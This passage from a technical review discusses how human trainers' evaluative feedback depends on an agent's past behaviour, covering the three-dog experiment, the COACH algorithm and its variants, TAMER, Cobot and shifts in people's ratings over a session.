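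An agent can gain from treating silence as approval even when the silence is evidence of disapproval, so such a gain doesn't show that people mean approval when they say nothing. Pac-Man played much better than chance in the videos, and an agent that treated every move in them as good did better than one that treated every move as bad. If nine out of ten moves are good, the odds that a move is good are 9 to 1 before the teacher responds. Silence from the reward-focused trainer in the earlier example would reduce those odds by a factor of 4.6, leaving them at about 2 to 1 in favour. Cederborg and colleagues give a similar warning about inferring what silence means, and say that the question needs tests in other tasks.

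Some designers don't count silence as feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from its users' reactions, which a separate model scores from 0 to 100. The scoring model's training data included 5,739 silent or non-committal replies, all labelled "null" instead of good or bad. COACH also leaves the policy unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback.

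### When the verdict itself changes

The main limit of SABL, I-SABL and Advise is the assumption that the same action in the same situation should always be judged the same way. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that none of them allows feedback to depend on the agent's current policy.

This is a problem even if the trainer only gives less feedback over time. Suppose the reward-focused trainer in the example praises the dog three times for running up, then stops because the dog has learned it. The praise favours up over any other direction by 9³, or 729 to 1. Each silence then divides those odds by 4.6, and after five silences SABL ranks a different direction highest. I-SABL would raise its estimate of μ⁺ as the silences accumulated, which should reduce the effect, but it still fits one strategy to the whole session. Loftin and colleagues suggest extending the model to trainers who change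 strategy.

That extension wouldn't help if the trainer praises an action when the dog is bad at the task and punishes the same action when the dog is good at it. SABL has to treat one of the two responses as an error, and the two cancel out. A model would need to include what the trainer expects of the agent. *MILE* (2025) does this for people who supervise a robot and can take over the controls. It assumes that they step in only when their own action is better than the one they expect from the robot by enough to justify the effort. If they leave the robot alone, they may expect it to do well, or they may find taking over too much work.

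The rat-chasing task could hardly have exposed this problem. For each rat, one direction was right and the other three were equally useless, so the dog could never make a move that was better than its usual behaviour but still wrong.

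## The same step taken by a bad, an alright and a good dog

The main experimental evidence that feedback is policy-dependent comes from MacGlashan and colleagues, who tested this with virtual dogs. Their result led them to design COACH, which uses feedback as an estimate of the advantage.

### Three dogs and one detour

Workers on Mechanical Turk trained a dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on the green squares. The researchers told them that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green. An alright dog avoided the green but took a detour, going left and then up. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green.

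Each trainer then watched a dog make three trips from the same starting square. After every step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" in the middle and labels for scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats. On the first two trips, the dog behaved like a bad, an alright or a good dog, depending on the trainer's group. On the third, every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared the groups' feedback on the first step of that trip, when the dog moved left.

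| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation | Advantage in an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | +3 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | 0 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | −1 |

The last column is for a hypothetical trainer who values the bad route at 0, the alright route at 3 and the good route at 4, and who expects the dog to keep doing what it did on the first two trips.

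Trainers of bad dogs gave higher feedback than either of the other groups (both p < 0.01, corrected for multiple comparisons). The same step from the same square therefore received different feedback depending on how the dog had behaved before.

It is less certain that trainers praised the bad dog's step rather than just blaming it less. The mean of +9.8 was significantly above zero only in a one-tailed test (p < 0.05), and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09. Trainers also disagreed. Half gave at least +24, so the other half must have averaged below zero for the mean to be +9.8.

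MacGlashan and colleagues do not say in their article how many people took part. The means, standard deviations and test statistics suggest roughly 20 to 25 people in each group.

### The dog that had not changed

The advantage predicts praise for the bad dog's step, no feedback for the alright dog's and blame for the good dog's. The predictions for the bad and good dogs have the right sign. The prediction for the alright dog is the strictest, because the advantage is zero if the dog always takes the same route, however much the trainer likes the detour. But the trainers of alright dogs gave clear blame (p < 0.01, two-tailed).

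MacGlashan and colleagues had predicted only that feedback would be more positive for the bad dog than for the other two, and it was. Their experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that feedback depends on the dog's policy than that the advantage is the right formula for that dependence.

The advantage also predicts more blame for the good dog than for the alright one. The good dog instead received 7.5 points less blame, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 22 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 21 points less blame for the good dog to 6 points more. The detour adds only a few steps for a good dog, so the advantage might predict a difference too small for this experiment to detect. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a 7.5-point difference would require about 145 people per group.

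The three means are roughly what we would expect if trainers judged the detour to be worth about −15, and those whose dog had been walking through the green added about 25 because it had improved. Trainers whose dog had been good don't seem to have subtracted anything because it had got worse. Under Kahneman and Tversky's theory, we would expect the decline to have a larger effect than the improvement. However, the bad dog had changed more, since it had stopped breaking a rule while the good dog had only become a little slower.

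### Why blame a dog for its usual route?

The advantage could still justify blaming the alright dog if trainers, who have to guess the policy, thought the dog sometimes took the best route. Suppose a trainer thinks it does so 20 per cent of the time and takes the detour otherwise. With the values in the example, the dog's average is 3.2, so the detour has an advantage of −0.2 and deserves mild blame. But if another trainer thinks a good dog takes the best route 90 per cent of the time, its average is 3.9 and the detour has an advantage of −0.9. The good dog should then get more than four times as much blame. The two dogs would get equal blame only if trainers thought they were equally likely to take the best route, despite having just watched one of them take the detour twice. This seems unlikely, because the trainers in the garden experiments were good at judging a dog's ability.

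Trainers may instead have expected the dog to improve. Someone who has scolded a dog for the same detour on two trips might expect it to stop by the third, and be annoyed when it doesn't. This could also explain why the good dog got no more blame than the alright one, since the good dog's trainer was seeing its first mistake. But this explanation changes the theory, because the trainer would be comparing the dog with what it should have learned by now rather than with what it currently does.

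The simplest explanation for the blame is that trainers judged the step against the goal. The instructions asked for the fastest safe route, and the detour was slower. On its own, a fixed standard like this predicts about equal blame for all three dogs. The experiment found that for the alright and good dogs, but not for the bad dog.

Trainers could have combined the two standards, judging the step partly against the goal and partly against the dog's past. The garden experiments suggested a similar mixture, because people kept praising correct steps by a dog that had been perfect for days. Likewise, people in this experiment kept blaming a wrong step by a dog that had always taken it. But a simple mixture makes the response to the good dog hard to explain, because its step fell short of both standards and should have received the most blame.

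Teaching in stages fits the pattern better. MacGlashan and colleagues note that behaviour analysts, who study how to change behaviour with rewards and punishments, teach trainers to praise an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punish it once the learner has made that improvement. A trainer might first teach the dog to keep off the green and then to hurry. The bad dog is still in the first lesson, so its detour is a success. The alright and good dogs have already passed that lesson, so the detour is a mistake, and about equally bad from either.

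MacGlashan and colleagues present this strategy as support for the advantage, which also turns from positive to negative as an agent improves. But the detour's advantage turns negative only when the dog starts doing something better, whereas a trainer who teaches in stages can start punishing the detour as soon as the dog takes it reliably. The blame for the alright dog suggests that the trainers were teaching in stages. This is a guess about their reasons, and the experiment did not test it.

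### What the trainer heard and what the trainer saw

The experiment also can't show which part of the trainer's experience set the reference point. Trainers who heard that a dog was bad then saw it behave badly twice, so the description and the behaviour always agreed. The article isn't entirely clear about whether each trainer heard only the label for their own dog. The trainers' own earlier ratings probably differed between the dogs too. Someone who has just scolded a dog for a whole trip through the green may give the next decent step +24 partly out of relief.

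If past behaviour sets the trainer's reference point, the agent can estimate it from its own records, but if a description sets it, the agent needs information about what the trainer was told. Two trainers given different descriptions may then disagree about the next step even if they have watched the same behaviour.

An experimenter could separate them by giving some trainers a false description. The table shows the feedback each explanation predicts for the detour.

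| Trainer hears that the dog is | Trainer sees it behave | If behaviour sets the reference point | If the description sets it | If only the goal matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Badly | Praise | Praise | Blame |
| Bad | Well | Blame | Praise | Blame |
| Good | Badly | Praise | Blame | Blame |
| Good | Well | Blame | Blame | Blame |

The second and third rows are the informative ones. Trainers might stop believing a false description after a trip or two, so the experimenter should vary how many trips they see. Asking them before the last trip which route they expect would measure the reference point directly. Some trainers should also watch the early trips without rating them, to show whether scolding by the other trainers affects what follows. Another group should get no description.

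The experiment would also need an alright dog, because that group produced the result the advantage can't explain. Its trainers' ratings of the detour on the first and second trips would be especially useful, since MacGlashan and colleagues report only those from the third. If the ratings became more negative from trip to trip, the trainers were probably losing patience with a dog that ignored them. If the ratings stayed the same, the trainers were more likely applying a fixed standard.

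### Talking to a robot dinosaur

People also seem to take an agent's history into account when they can respond in their own words. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008) had people talk freely to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. What people said, or how they said it, varied with how well the robot had done so far. Kim and colleagues concluded that human feedback violates two common assumptions about reward: that it stays the same over time and that it doesn't depend on how the agent reached its present situation.

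This makes it less likely that policy-dependence comes only from sliders and labelled dogs, but it is weaker evidence for any particular reference point. A person who gets louder each time a robot fails is responding to the robot's history, but isn't necessarily comparing its latest choice with its average.

People also spoke before the robot had finished acting. Kim and colleagues distinguish between direction, which comes before an action, guidance, which comes while the robot is showing what it intends to do, and feedback, which comes after the action is complete. A robot that keeps failing may simply need more direction. To show that the feedback itself depends on history, a researcher would have to compare only the comments people made after similar actions.

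### When feedback tapers off

Trainers often give less feedback as training goes on. This could be because they come to expect more and so find less to praise. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers may simply be tired.

A tired trainer gives less praise and less blame whatever the agent does, while a trainer with a rising standard gives less praise for the same action and may start to blame it. Tiredness can't explain why the groups differed in the three-dog experiment, because every session had only three short trips and trainers rated every step. But this doesn't mean that a rising standard explains the tapering in longer sessions.

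One of the longest records of such tapering is in *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues. Cobot was a program that learned from users of LambdaMOO, an online world where people chatted by text. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, commenting on the mood of the room or starting a "roll call", a word game in which everyone who shares a feeling says so. Users could reward or punish it, and it also counted a hug as mild reward and a spank as mild punishment.

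Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Its average reward fell over the five months. In an ordinary reinforcement learning task, that would mean the agent was failing to learn.

Cobot had learned the preferences of at least its keenest trainers. User M, who gave feedback 594 times, loved roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for User M chose them 99 per cent of the time. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred social commentary. Yet both users gave feedback less often over time.

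Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. Tastes may have changed, because LambdaMOO's users valued novelty and a popular feature could become irritating. User O, for example, seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had already been several. Users may also have stopped responding once Cobot was doing what they wanted, neither rewarding its correct actions nor punishing its occasional mistakes.

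The second explanation is consistent with only half of the advantage account. That account predicts that praise fades as an agent settles into the right behaviour, but that a rare mistake then earns the strongest blame, because it falls furthest below the agent's average. If users let such mistakes pass, their feedback did not track the advantage. The total amount of feedback can't show whether they did, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes receives less blame even from a trainer who has become stricter about each one.

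Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents* (2012), came closer to separating fatigue from satisfaction. They had students train TAMER to play Tetris. In their first experiment, 27 students knew they were teaching the program and 30 thought they were criticising a recording. Some of the researchers expected the teachers to give much less feedback once the program played reasonably well. But the two groups gave feedback about equally often over 720 moves, and the data made equal frequency four to five times as likely as a difference. So teachers don't seem to go quiet mainly because they think their job is done. Fatigue and a rising standard would both affect the two groups alike.

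In the second experiment, some students trained a program that reacted to silence. When their feedback became less frequent, it more often chose moves it predicted they would dislike. A satisfied trainer would presumably start responding again, while a tired one would stay quiet. Across all the students, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the reactive program and an ordinary one. Among those who had trained a good player, the ten with the reactive program gave more feedback than the 16 with the ordinary one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

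This hints that some quiet trainers still had energy to spare, but the evidence is weak because the groups were small and Knox and colleagues chose them by how well their programs had played. The extra feedback didn't help the programs. Across all the students, those with an ordinary program trained better players.

Instructions also affect how much feedback people give. In their first experiment, Knox and colleagues told students to press a key if the program had made a good or bad move. In the second, they told students to press it if they felt that reward or punishment was necessary, and those with the ordinary program gave less feedback than students in the first experiment. People evidently have opinions about many moves that they don't think are worth a key press, so when they stop giving feedback, their opinion of the agent may not have changed.

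A better test would have a well-trained agent repeat, late in a long session, some of the mediocre moves that the trainer had praised at the start. A tired trainer would give little feedback. A trainer who had gone quiet out of satisfaction would respond again and judge the moves as before, while a trainer whose standard had risen would punish them.

### Since 2017

A brief search of papers published since June 2024 found no replication of the three-dog experiment. Researchers still rely on it, and sometimes state its result too strongly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods that change an agent's reward during training, cites it as showing that trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current competence rather than absolute performance. The trainers of bad dogs did reward improvement, but the other two groups'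 feedback fits a judgement of absolute performance at least as well.

*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) reports that people teaching social norms to a simulated robot switched between telling it what to do and evaluating what it had done, depending on how expert it seemed and how well it was learning. A trainer's opinion of an agent can therefore affect whether they give evaluative feedback at all, as well as whether that feedback is positive. Ji and Chen found that people gave nearly identical behaviour very different feedback at different times, but did not vary what people expected of the agent.

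It is also unclear how well people notice changes in an agent. The trainers in the garden experiments were only fair at judging improvement from one day to the next, and according to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), researchers have paid little attention to how users can tell whether their feedback made a policy better. The bad dog's change was easy to see because it suddenly stopped walking through the green. Most learning agents improve in much smaller steps, and a trainer who doesn't notice an improvement has no reason to praise it.

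## COACH, an algorithm that reads feedback as improvement on current behaviour

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses feedback to change an agent's policy directly, without first learning to predict that feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues designed it in response to their three-dog experiment.

Zhang and colleagues explain that TAMER treats feedback as roughly the value of an action under the policy the trainer wants, which stays the same throughout training. COACH instead treats feedback as the action's advantage over the agent's current policy, which changes with every update.

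### Putting the trainer in the critic's place

COACH is based on actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms with two parts. The actor is the agent's policy. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each state, and after every step it compares the result with its estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic values the current state at 5. The agent earns a reward of 1 and reaches a state worth 6, and the discount factor is 0.9. Then δ = 1 + 5.4 − 5 = +1.4, so the step went better than expected. If the critic's values are accurate, the average δ for an action is its advantage. COACH uses the trainer's feedback in place of δ. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes this as the human replacing the critic.

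The justification comes from a theorem that Richard Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters and ρ for the discounted total reward the agent can expect from its starting state. Then

∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a)

Here π(s,a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and d(s) measures how often it visits s, with later visits counting for less. ∇ is the gradient, which is how a quantity changes as each parameter increases. To earn more reward, the agent should make actions with a high Q more likely, especially in states it visits often.

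The agent can't add up every state and action, but it can estimate the sum from experience. It takes action a only a fraction π(s,a) of the time, so it divides by that fraction to stop frequent actions from counting too much. This gives COACH's update rule, where f is the feedback and α is the learning rate:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

MacGlashan and colleagues show that the policy converges to a local optimum if the average feedback for each action equals Q(s,a) − v(s), where v(s) can be any number that doesn't depend on the action. The average feedback can therefore be Q itself, when v(s) is 0, or the advantage, when v(s) is V(s). No small change would improve a locally optimal policy, although a very different policy might be better.

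### Three actions worth 0, 5 and 10

Suppose three actions have Q values of 0, 5 and 10, which do not change as the agent learns. The table gives the advantage feedback for each action during training.

| What the agent usually does | V(s) | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes the worst half the time and the best half the time | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
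| Takes the best nine times in ten, otherwise the worst | 9 | −9 | −4 | +1 |
| Takes the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

MacGlashan and colleagues connect the advantage with three strategies that professional trainers learn. One is *diminishing praise*, in which the best action gets +10 when it is new to the agent and nothing once it is a habit. The trainer therefore has less to do as training goes on and can stop without announcing that training is over.

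With *graded praise*, the size of the feedback reflects the size of the improvement. When the agent usually takes the worst action, the best action gets twice as much praise as the middle one. The agent can also use large feedback to identify which behaviour most needs to change.

Trainers can also *reward intermediate steps*. A trainer might give the middle action +5 when the agent usually takes the worst action and −5 when it usually takes the best. The positive rating reinforces improvement before the agent has found the best action. COACH can learn from both ratings because each was correct for the agent's policy at the time.

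For their simulations, MacGlashan and colleagues gave every action a numerical preference, θ(s,a), and made the action's probability, π(s,a), proportional to e^θ(s,a). Each update then changes the preference for the chosen action a by α f (1 − π(s,a)) and the preference for every other action b by −α f π(s,b).

Suppose α is 0.05 and the agent starts with a one-in-three chance of taking each action, so V(s) is 5. If it takes the best action and receives +5, the probability of that action rises from 33 to 39 per cent.

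The same formula limits the harm from trainers who keep praising a perfect agent, as many did in the garden experiments. When π(s,a) is 1, the factor 1 − π(s,a) is 0, so more praise has no effect.

### Why a constant shift cancels, and what it still costs

If a generous trainer adds k to the feedback for every action in a state, the average effect on the policy is zero:

Σ_a π(s,a) × k ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a) = k Σ_a ∇π(s,a)

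= k ∇ Σ_a π(s,a) = k ∇1 = 0

The second line uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1, so changing θ can't change their sum.

A single update can still move the preferences in the wrong direction. If the trainer in the example adds 10 to every feedback value and the agent takes the worst action, it receives +5 instead of −5, and that action's probability rises from 33 to 39 per cent. The best action would have received +15, so on average the preferences change just as they would without the shift. But the variance of the change in the best action's preference is 19 times as large.

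If an agent receives praise for an action it took by chance, it becomes more likely to repeat that action and may not try the alternatives often enough to find out that they earn more. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*. They tested an agent with two actions, worth 1 and 0, and added 1 to both rewards. In 100 runs at each of three learning rates, the agent got stuck on the worse action in 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs, most often at the highest rate.

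They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes very large changes after rare actions. The ordinary gradient in COACH's basic rule is less prone to this failure, and Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for it in the same two-action problem. For the natural gradient, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting V(s) from the reward, with a suitable learning rate, makes the agent converge to the best policy. This helps by making the updates less aggressive, even though the variance can still grow without limit. If a trainer does judge actions against the agent's average, the feedback already has V(s) subtracted.

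Only a constant shift cancels. Weakened or withheld blame changes the feedback for some actions more than for others.

### Feedback that arrives late

The basic rule assumes that feedback comes straight after the action it is about. Real-time COACH, the version for robots and other fast agents, allows for the trainer's reaction time by applying feedback to the action taken d steps earlier. It also adds up repeated presses, so a trainer can give stronger feedback by pressing several times.

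To let one press affect a series of actions, the algorithm keeps an eligibility trace, e, which is a fading record of the changes that would make recent actions more likely:

e ← λe + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

θ ← θ + α f e

λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. At 0, feedback affects only one action. At 0.5, the action before it gets half as much weight, and the one before that a quarter. When the trainer gives no feedback, θ stays the same but the trace still records the action, so later feedback can still apply to that action. Real-time COACH keeps several traces with different values of λ and lets the trainer choose between them, directly or by the strength of the feedback.

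Eligibility traces don't bias learning when the feedback is the true advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* shows that later advantages average zero whatever the agent did earlier, so they add only noise. A generous trainer's extra praise doesn't average zero, so it accumulates. If the trainer adds k to the feedback at every step, an action is credited with k for its own step and a trace-weighted k for each later step, up to a total of k / (1 − λ). If the task ends when the agent reaches the goal, actions that delay the ending receive more of this extra credit, so the shift no longer cancels.

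The same paper found another problem with long traces. COACH gives updates late in an attempt the same weight as early ones, although the policy gradient discounts them. Suppose a trainer reports only immediate rewards. Going right earns 10 at once, while going left earns 4 and then 10. With a discount factor of 0.5, right is better (10 against 9). With a trace that doesn't fade, COACH treats left as worth 14 and goes left.

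The paper's own version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the attempt began. The paper proves that E-COACH converges when the feedback is an immediate reward, a right-or-wrong label or an advantage. For labels, though, the proof assumes that a correct agent keeps earning praise forever, so in a task that ends at the goal, a loop with net positive feedback could still earn more than the correct route.

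### Where COACH wins and loses in simulation

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER on a grid eight squares wide and five high. The agent started in one corner and had to reach another corner on the same edge without crossing the six squares between them. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times and compared the median number of steps to the goal.

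| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Task*: +5 at the goal, −1 on squares to avoid, otherwise 0 | Best | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace; reasonable with λ = 0.9, but slower than Q-learning |
| *Action*: as above, but +1 for each step that matches the best policy | Poor, because it found positive circuits | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| *Improvement*: the advantage over the agent's current policy | Mostly poor; 14 per cent of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29 per cent of runs never improved | Best |

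COACH ranked first among the algorithms only when the feedback was exactly what its theory assumes, and a program with full knowledge of the agent's policy calculated that feedback. The ranking is therefore little evidence of how well COACH would learn from a person. It is more encouraging that COACH also learned well from action feedback, which doesn't change with the policy.

COACH needed a trace to learn from task feedback, but with action feedback a long trace could lead it into positive circuits, as happened with Q-learning. The published action-feedback results used COACH without a trace, so they don't test this.

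The simplified TAMER also differed somewhat from Knox and Stone's algorithm. The article describes it as adding each piece of feedback to an action's score, whereas Knox and Stone's version moves a prediction towards the latest feedback.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* compared E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a ten-by-ten grid, running each ten times with rewards, labels and advantages as feedback. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. Q-learning's failures in the earlier simulation may therefore depend on the details of the task and the feedback.

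### Teaching a robot in under two minutes

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it drove forward or backward, turned left or right, or did nothing. The trainer, one of the article's authors, used a games controller to give +1, +4 or −1, and couldn't see the robot's camera feed.

The robot learned five behaviours. It learned to follow a pink ball, to approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near, and to "hide" by backing away from a near ball and turning away from a distant one. It also learned to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and to drive to the cylinder on its own. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach, including checking that it worked.

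The trainer used a method from animal training to teach the robot to find the cylinder. After the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave +4. The +4 button used a trace with λ = 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier would still have about 70 per cent of its original weight. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, and the weight halved in less than half a second. A single +4 could therefore reinforce the whole approach, and afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

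With the same trainer, TAMER learned the first three behaviours but failed at the two that combined several lessons. It gave credit only to actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the feedback, which was too short a period to reinforce the whole approach.

The study shows that COACH can work on a physical robot, but not that most people could use it. The trainer knew the algorithm and deliberately gave graded and diminishing praise. The article reports no learning curves or success rates.

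The robot also used a variant of the update rule that changes the preference for the chosen action directly, instead of following the gradient of its probability. The ordinary rule multiplies the change in that preference by 1 − π(s,a), so it responds slowly to feedback on actions the robot already takes often. If the robot takes an action 99 per cent of the time, this factor is only 0.01, and even strong negative feedback hardly changes the preference. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) also leaves out the policy gradient when learning from evaluative feedback, and predicts that including it would weaken the effect of feedback once probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

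If the trainer is generous, the direct rule strengthens the agent's existing habits, good or bad. In its simplest form, the rule adds αf to the preference for whichever action the agent took, so an extra k in the feedback raises each preference in proportion to how often the agent takes that action.

### How a small reward made TAMER unlearn

During the robot study, TAMER tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones. To show why, MacGlashan and colleagues set the robot a task: stay still whenever it saw the ball, and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first gave it many rapid rewards for staying still, which TAMER added together into one large signal, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder.

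When they put both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward.

Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 8 for staying and 4 for driving forward. The single press is worth 1, so the prediction for staying was 7 too high. If TAMER corrects 60 per cent of the error, the prediction falls to 3.8. Driving forward now has the higher prediction, even though the trainer has just praised staying.

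COACH doesn't have this problem, because positive feedback always makes the action that received it more likely. But that can be a mistake too, because a trainer who gives one press instead of eight may mean "not as good as last time" rather than "still right". If the trainer praises every action at least a little, poor actions also become more likely. COACH then depends on the agent trying better actions often enough to receive stronger praise for them.

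### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot's designers chose by hand which features of the camera image the algorithm would use. In 2019, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduced Deep COACH, in which a neural network learns a policy from raw images instead. It was an early attempt to do this with fewer than a hundred pieces of feedback, and it required several changes to COACH.

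Before the trainer gave any feedback, Deep COACH trained part of its network to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from the video game Minecraft. It then froze this part, so feedback only had to adjust two small layers. It also stored short sequences of actions, each ending in a piece of feedback, and learned from them repeatedly.

Reusing old feedback conflicts with COACH's assumption that feedback judges an action against the agent's current behaviour. Deep COACH adjusts for how likely the current policy is to take the old action, but not for how the trainer would judge that action now. In the three-action example, the trainer praises the middle action while the agent usually takes the worst. If Deep COACH reuses that praise after the agent has learned the best action, it strengthens an action the trainer would now punish.

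Deep COACH also included a bonus for keeping the probabilities of different actions close together, so that a few presses could change which action was most likely. The theory requires the agent to choose actions at random according to its policy, but the agent always took the most likely action because random choices would have made its behaviour hard for a trainer to judge.

Two of the paper's authors trained agents to walk to a gold block in a Minecraft room and to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. They slowed the game to give themselves time to react. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes.

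Deep COACH was compared with the original COACH and Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but on patrol it stopped frequently and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. Deep COACH had lapses too, but usually recovered. The original COACH did poorly at both tasks. It sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action that no amount of feedback could change, which is consistent with its weak response to feedback on actions it is already almost certain to take.

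In the block task, most of the trainers' feedback was blame for early mistakes, and they gave less praise and less blame as the agent improved. This differs from the generous praise in most earlier studies. But the trainers were two experts who knew the algorithm, and the paper left tests with ordinary users to later research.

### What later researchers kept

Later researchers have often kept the idea that trainers' standards change, but have mostly built on other algorithms. *Deep TAMER* (2017) had already reported that nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play a bowling video game, and that every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. *CREW* (2024) used a version of Deep TAMER, rather than COACH, in a study with 50 trainers.

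COACH doesn't build a model of the trainer, so it stops learning when the trainer leaves. GUIDE, a later system that uses live ratings as rewards, also learns to predict those ratings so that training can continue after the trainer leaves. Ji and Chen build on GUIDE and deal with changing standards by comparing ratings from the same few seconds.

COACH is still the standard example of an algorithm that treats human feedback as an advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it that way and notes that COACH's guarantee is of local convergence.

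### Can a trainer judge a policy they can't see?

The main objection to COACH is that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the agent to give exact advantages. MacGlashan and colleagues reply that trainers estimate the policy by watching the agent act.

Their reply is stronger than it looks, because the trainer's estimate of the agent's average doesn't have to be right. Suppose a trainer values the three actions correctly but thinks the agent averages 8 when it really averages 5. The feedback is then −8, −3 and +2 instead of −5, 0 and +5. Every rating is 3 too low, so the error cancels on average, as it would for a trainer with a fixed standard. The blame that trainers gave a dog for its usual detour is evidence that the advantage doesn't describe human feedback well, but COACH may still be able to learn from that feedback.

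A wrong guess about what the agent will do next is more serious, because it changes the trainer's estimate of Q. Suppose one action is worth 10 if the agent then makes the correct turn and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent currently turns correctly one time in five. Ignoring discounting, the action's Q is 2. A trainer who assumes the agent will turn correctly values the action at 10 and prefers it to another that is always worth 5. That may be good teaching if the agent is about to learn the turn, but the convergence result doesn't cover feedback based on that assumption.

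Deep COACH makes the policy even harder to judge. If one of three actions has a probability of 40 per cent and the other two have 30 per cent each, the agent takes the first action every time. To the trainer this looks like a fixed habit, although a little negative feedback would be enough to change it. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest studying how people picture an agent's policy and how far that picture differs from the actual policy.

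## Ratings that shift during a session

If a trainer's standard changes during a session, the trainer will rate identical behaviour differently. This is hard to detect in ordinary training because the agent is changing too, but a researcher can isolate changes in the trainer by showing the same behaviour twice.

### The same hundred clips twice

In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) showed each of 90 Mechanical Turk participants 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half of the participants rated the movement in each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The participants weren't told that the second 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice.

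On average, people in the good-or-bad group gave a clip the same rating both times in 76.3 per cent of cases. People using the 0–10 scale repeated their exact number only 25.2 per cent of the time, but came within one point 58.2 per cent of the time and within two points 77.7 per cent. Random ratings on the 0–10 scale would fall within two points of each other about 40 per cent of the time, which is less often than random good-or-bad ratings would match (50 per cent).

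Careless clicking could explain disagreements on single clips, but it should mostly cancel out in a person's average. Yet 74 of the 90 people changed their average rating by more than half a point on the 0–10 scale, or their share of "good" ratings by more than five percentage points. Either change is about a tenth of a mid-scale average. Of these people, 48 became more positive and 26 more negative.

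Random error can't easily account for so many changes. People in the good-or-bad group reversed an average of about 24 of their 100 ratings. If someone reversed that many at random, their share of "good" ratings would change by more than five percentage points only 31 per cent of the time, but it changed by that much for 33 of the 45 people in the group. In the 0–10 group, random differences of the size observed should move only a few per cent of people's averages by more than half a point, but 41 of 45 moved that far.

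The changes also went more often in one direction. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split as uneven as 48 to 26 would occur less than 2 per cent of the time.

Because the clips were identical, the raters must have changed, but it is less clear how. Yu and colleagues suggest that the task was simple and people expected the robot to do well, but people who expected this from the start would have no reason to rate the second half higher. Expectations may instead have fallen, since everyone had watched the robot fail in three of six attempts by the halfway point. People may also have grown more generous, or clicked "good" more readily as they got tired. Researchers can't separate these explanations without asking people what they expected.

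### How STEADY sorts the ratings

Yu and colleagues then built a filter for 0–10 ratings called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics). It turns each number into a label of good or bad, with a weight, so that algorithms designed for praise and blame can use it. STEADY works as follows:

1. It sorts the first 20 ratings into two piles, with ratings above their average in the good pile and the rest in the bad pile.
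2. For each new rating, it tries both piles and chooses the one that leaves the piles further apart. It measures the gap by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the ratings in one pile would have to move to match the other.
3. It gives the rating a weight, based on where the rating falls within its pile.
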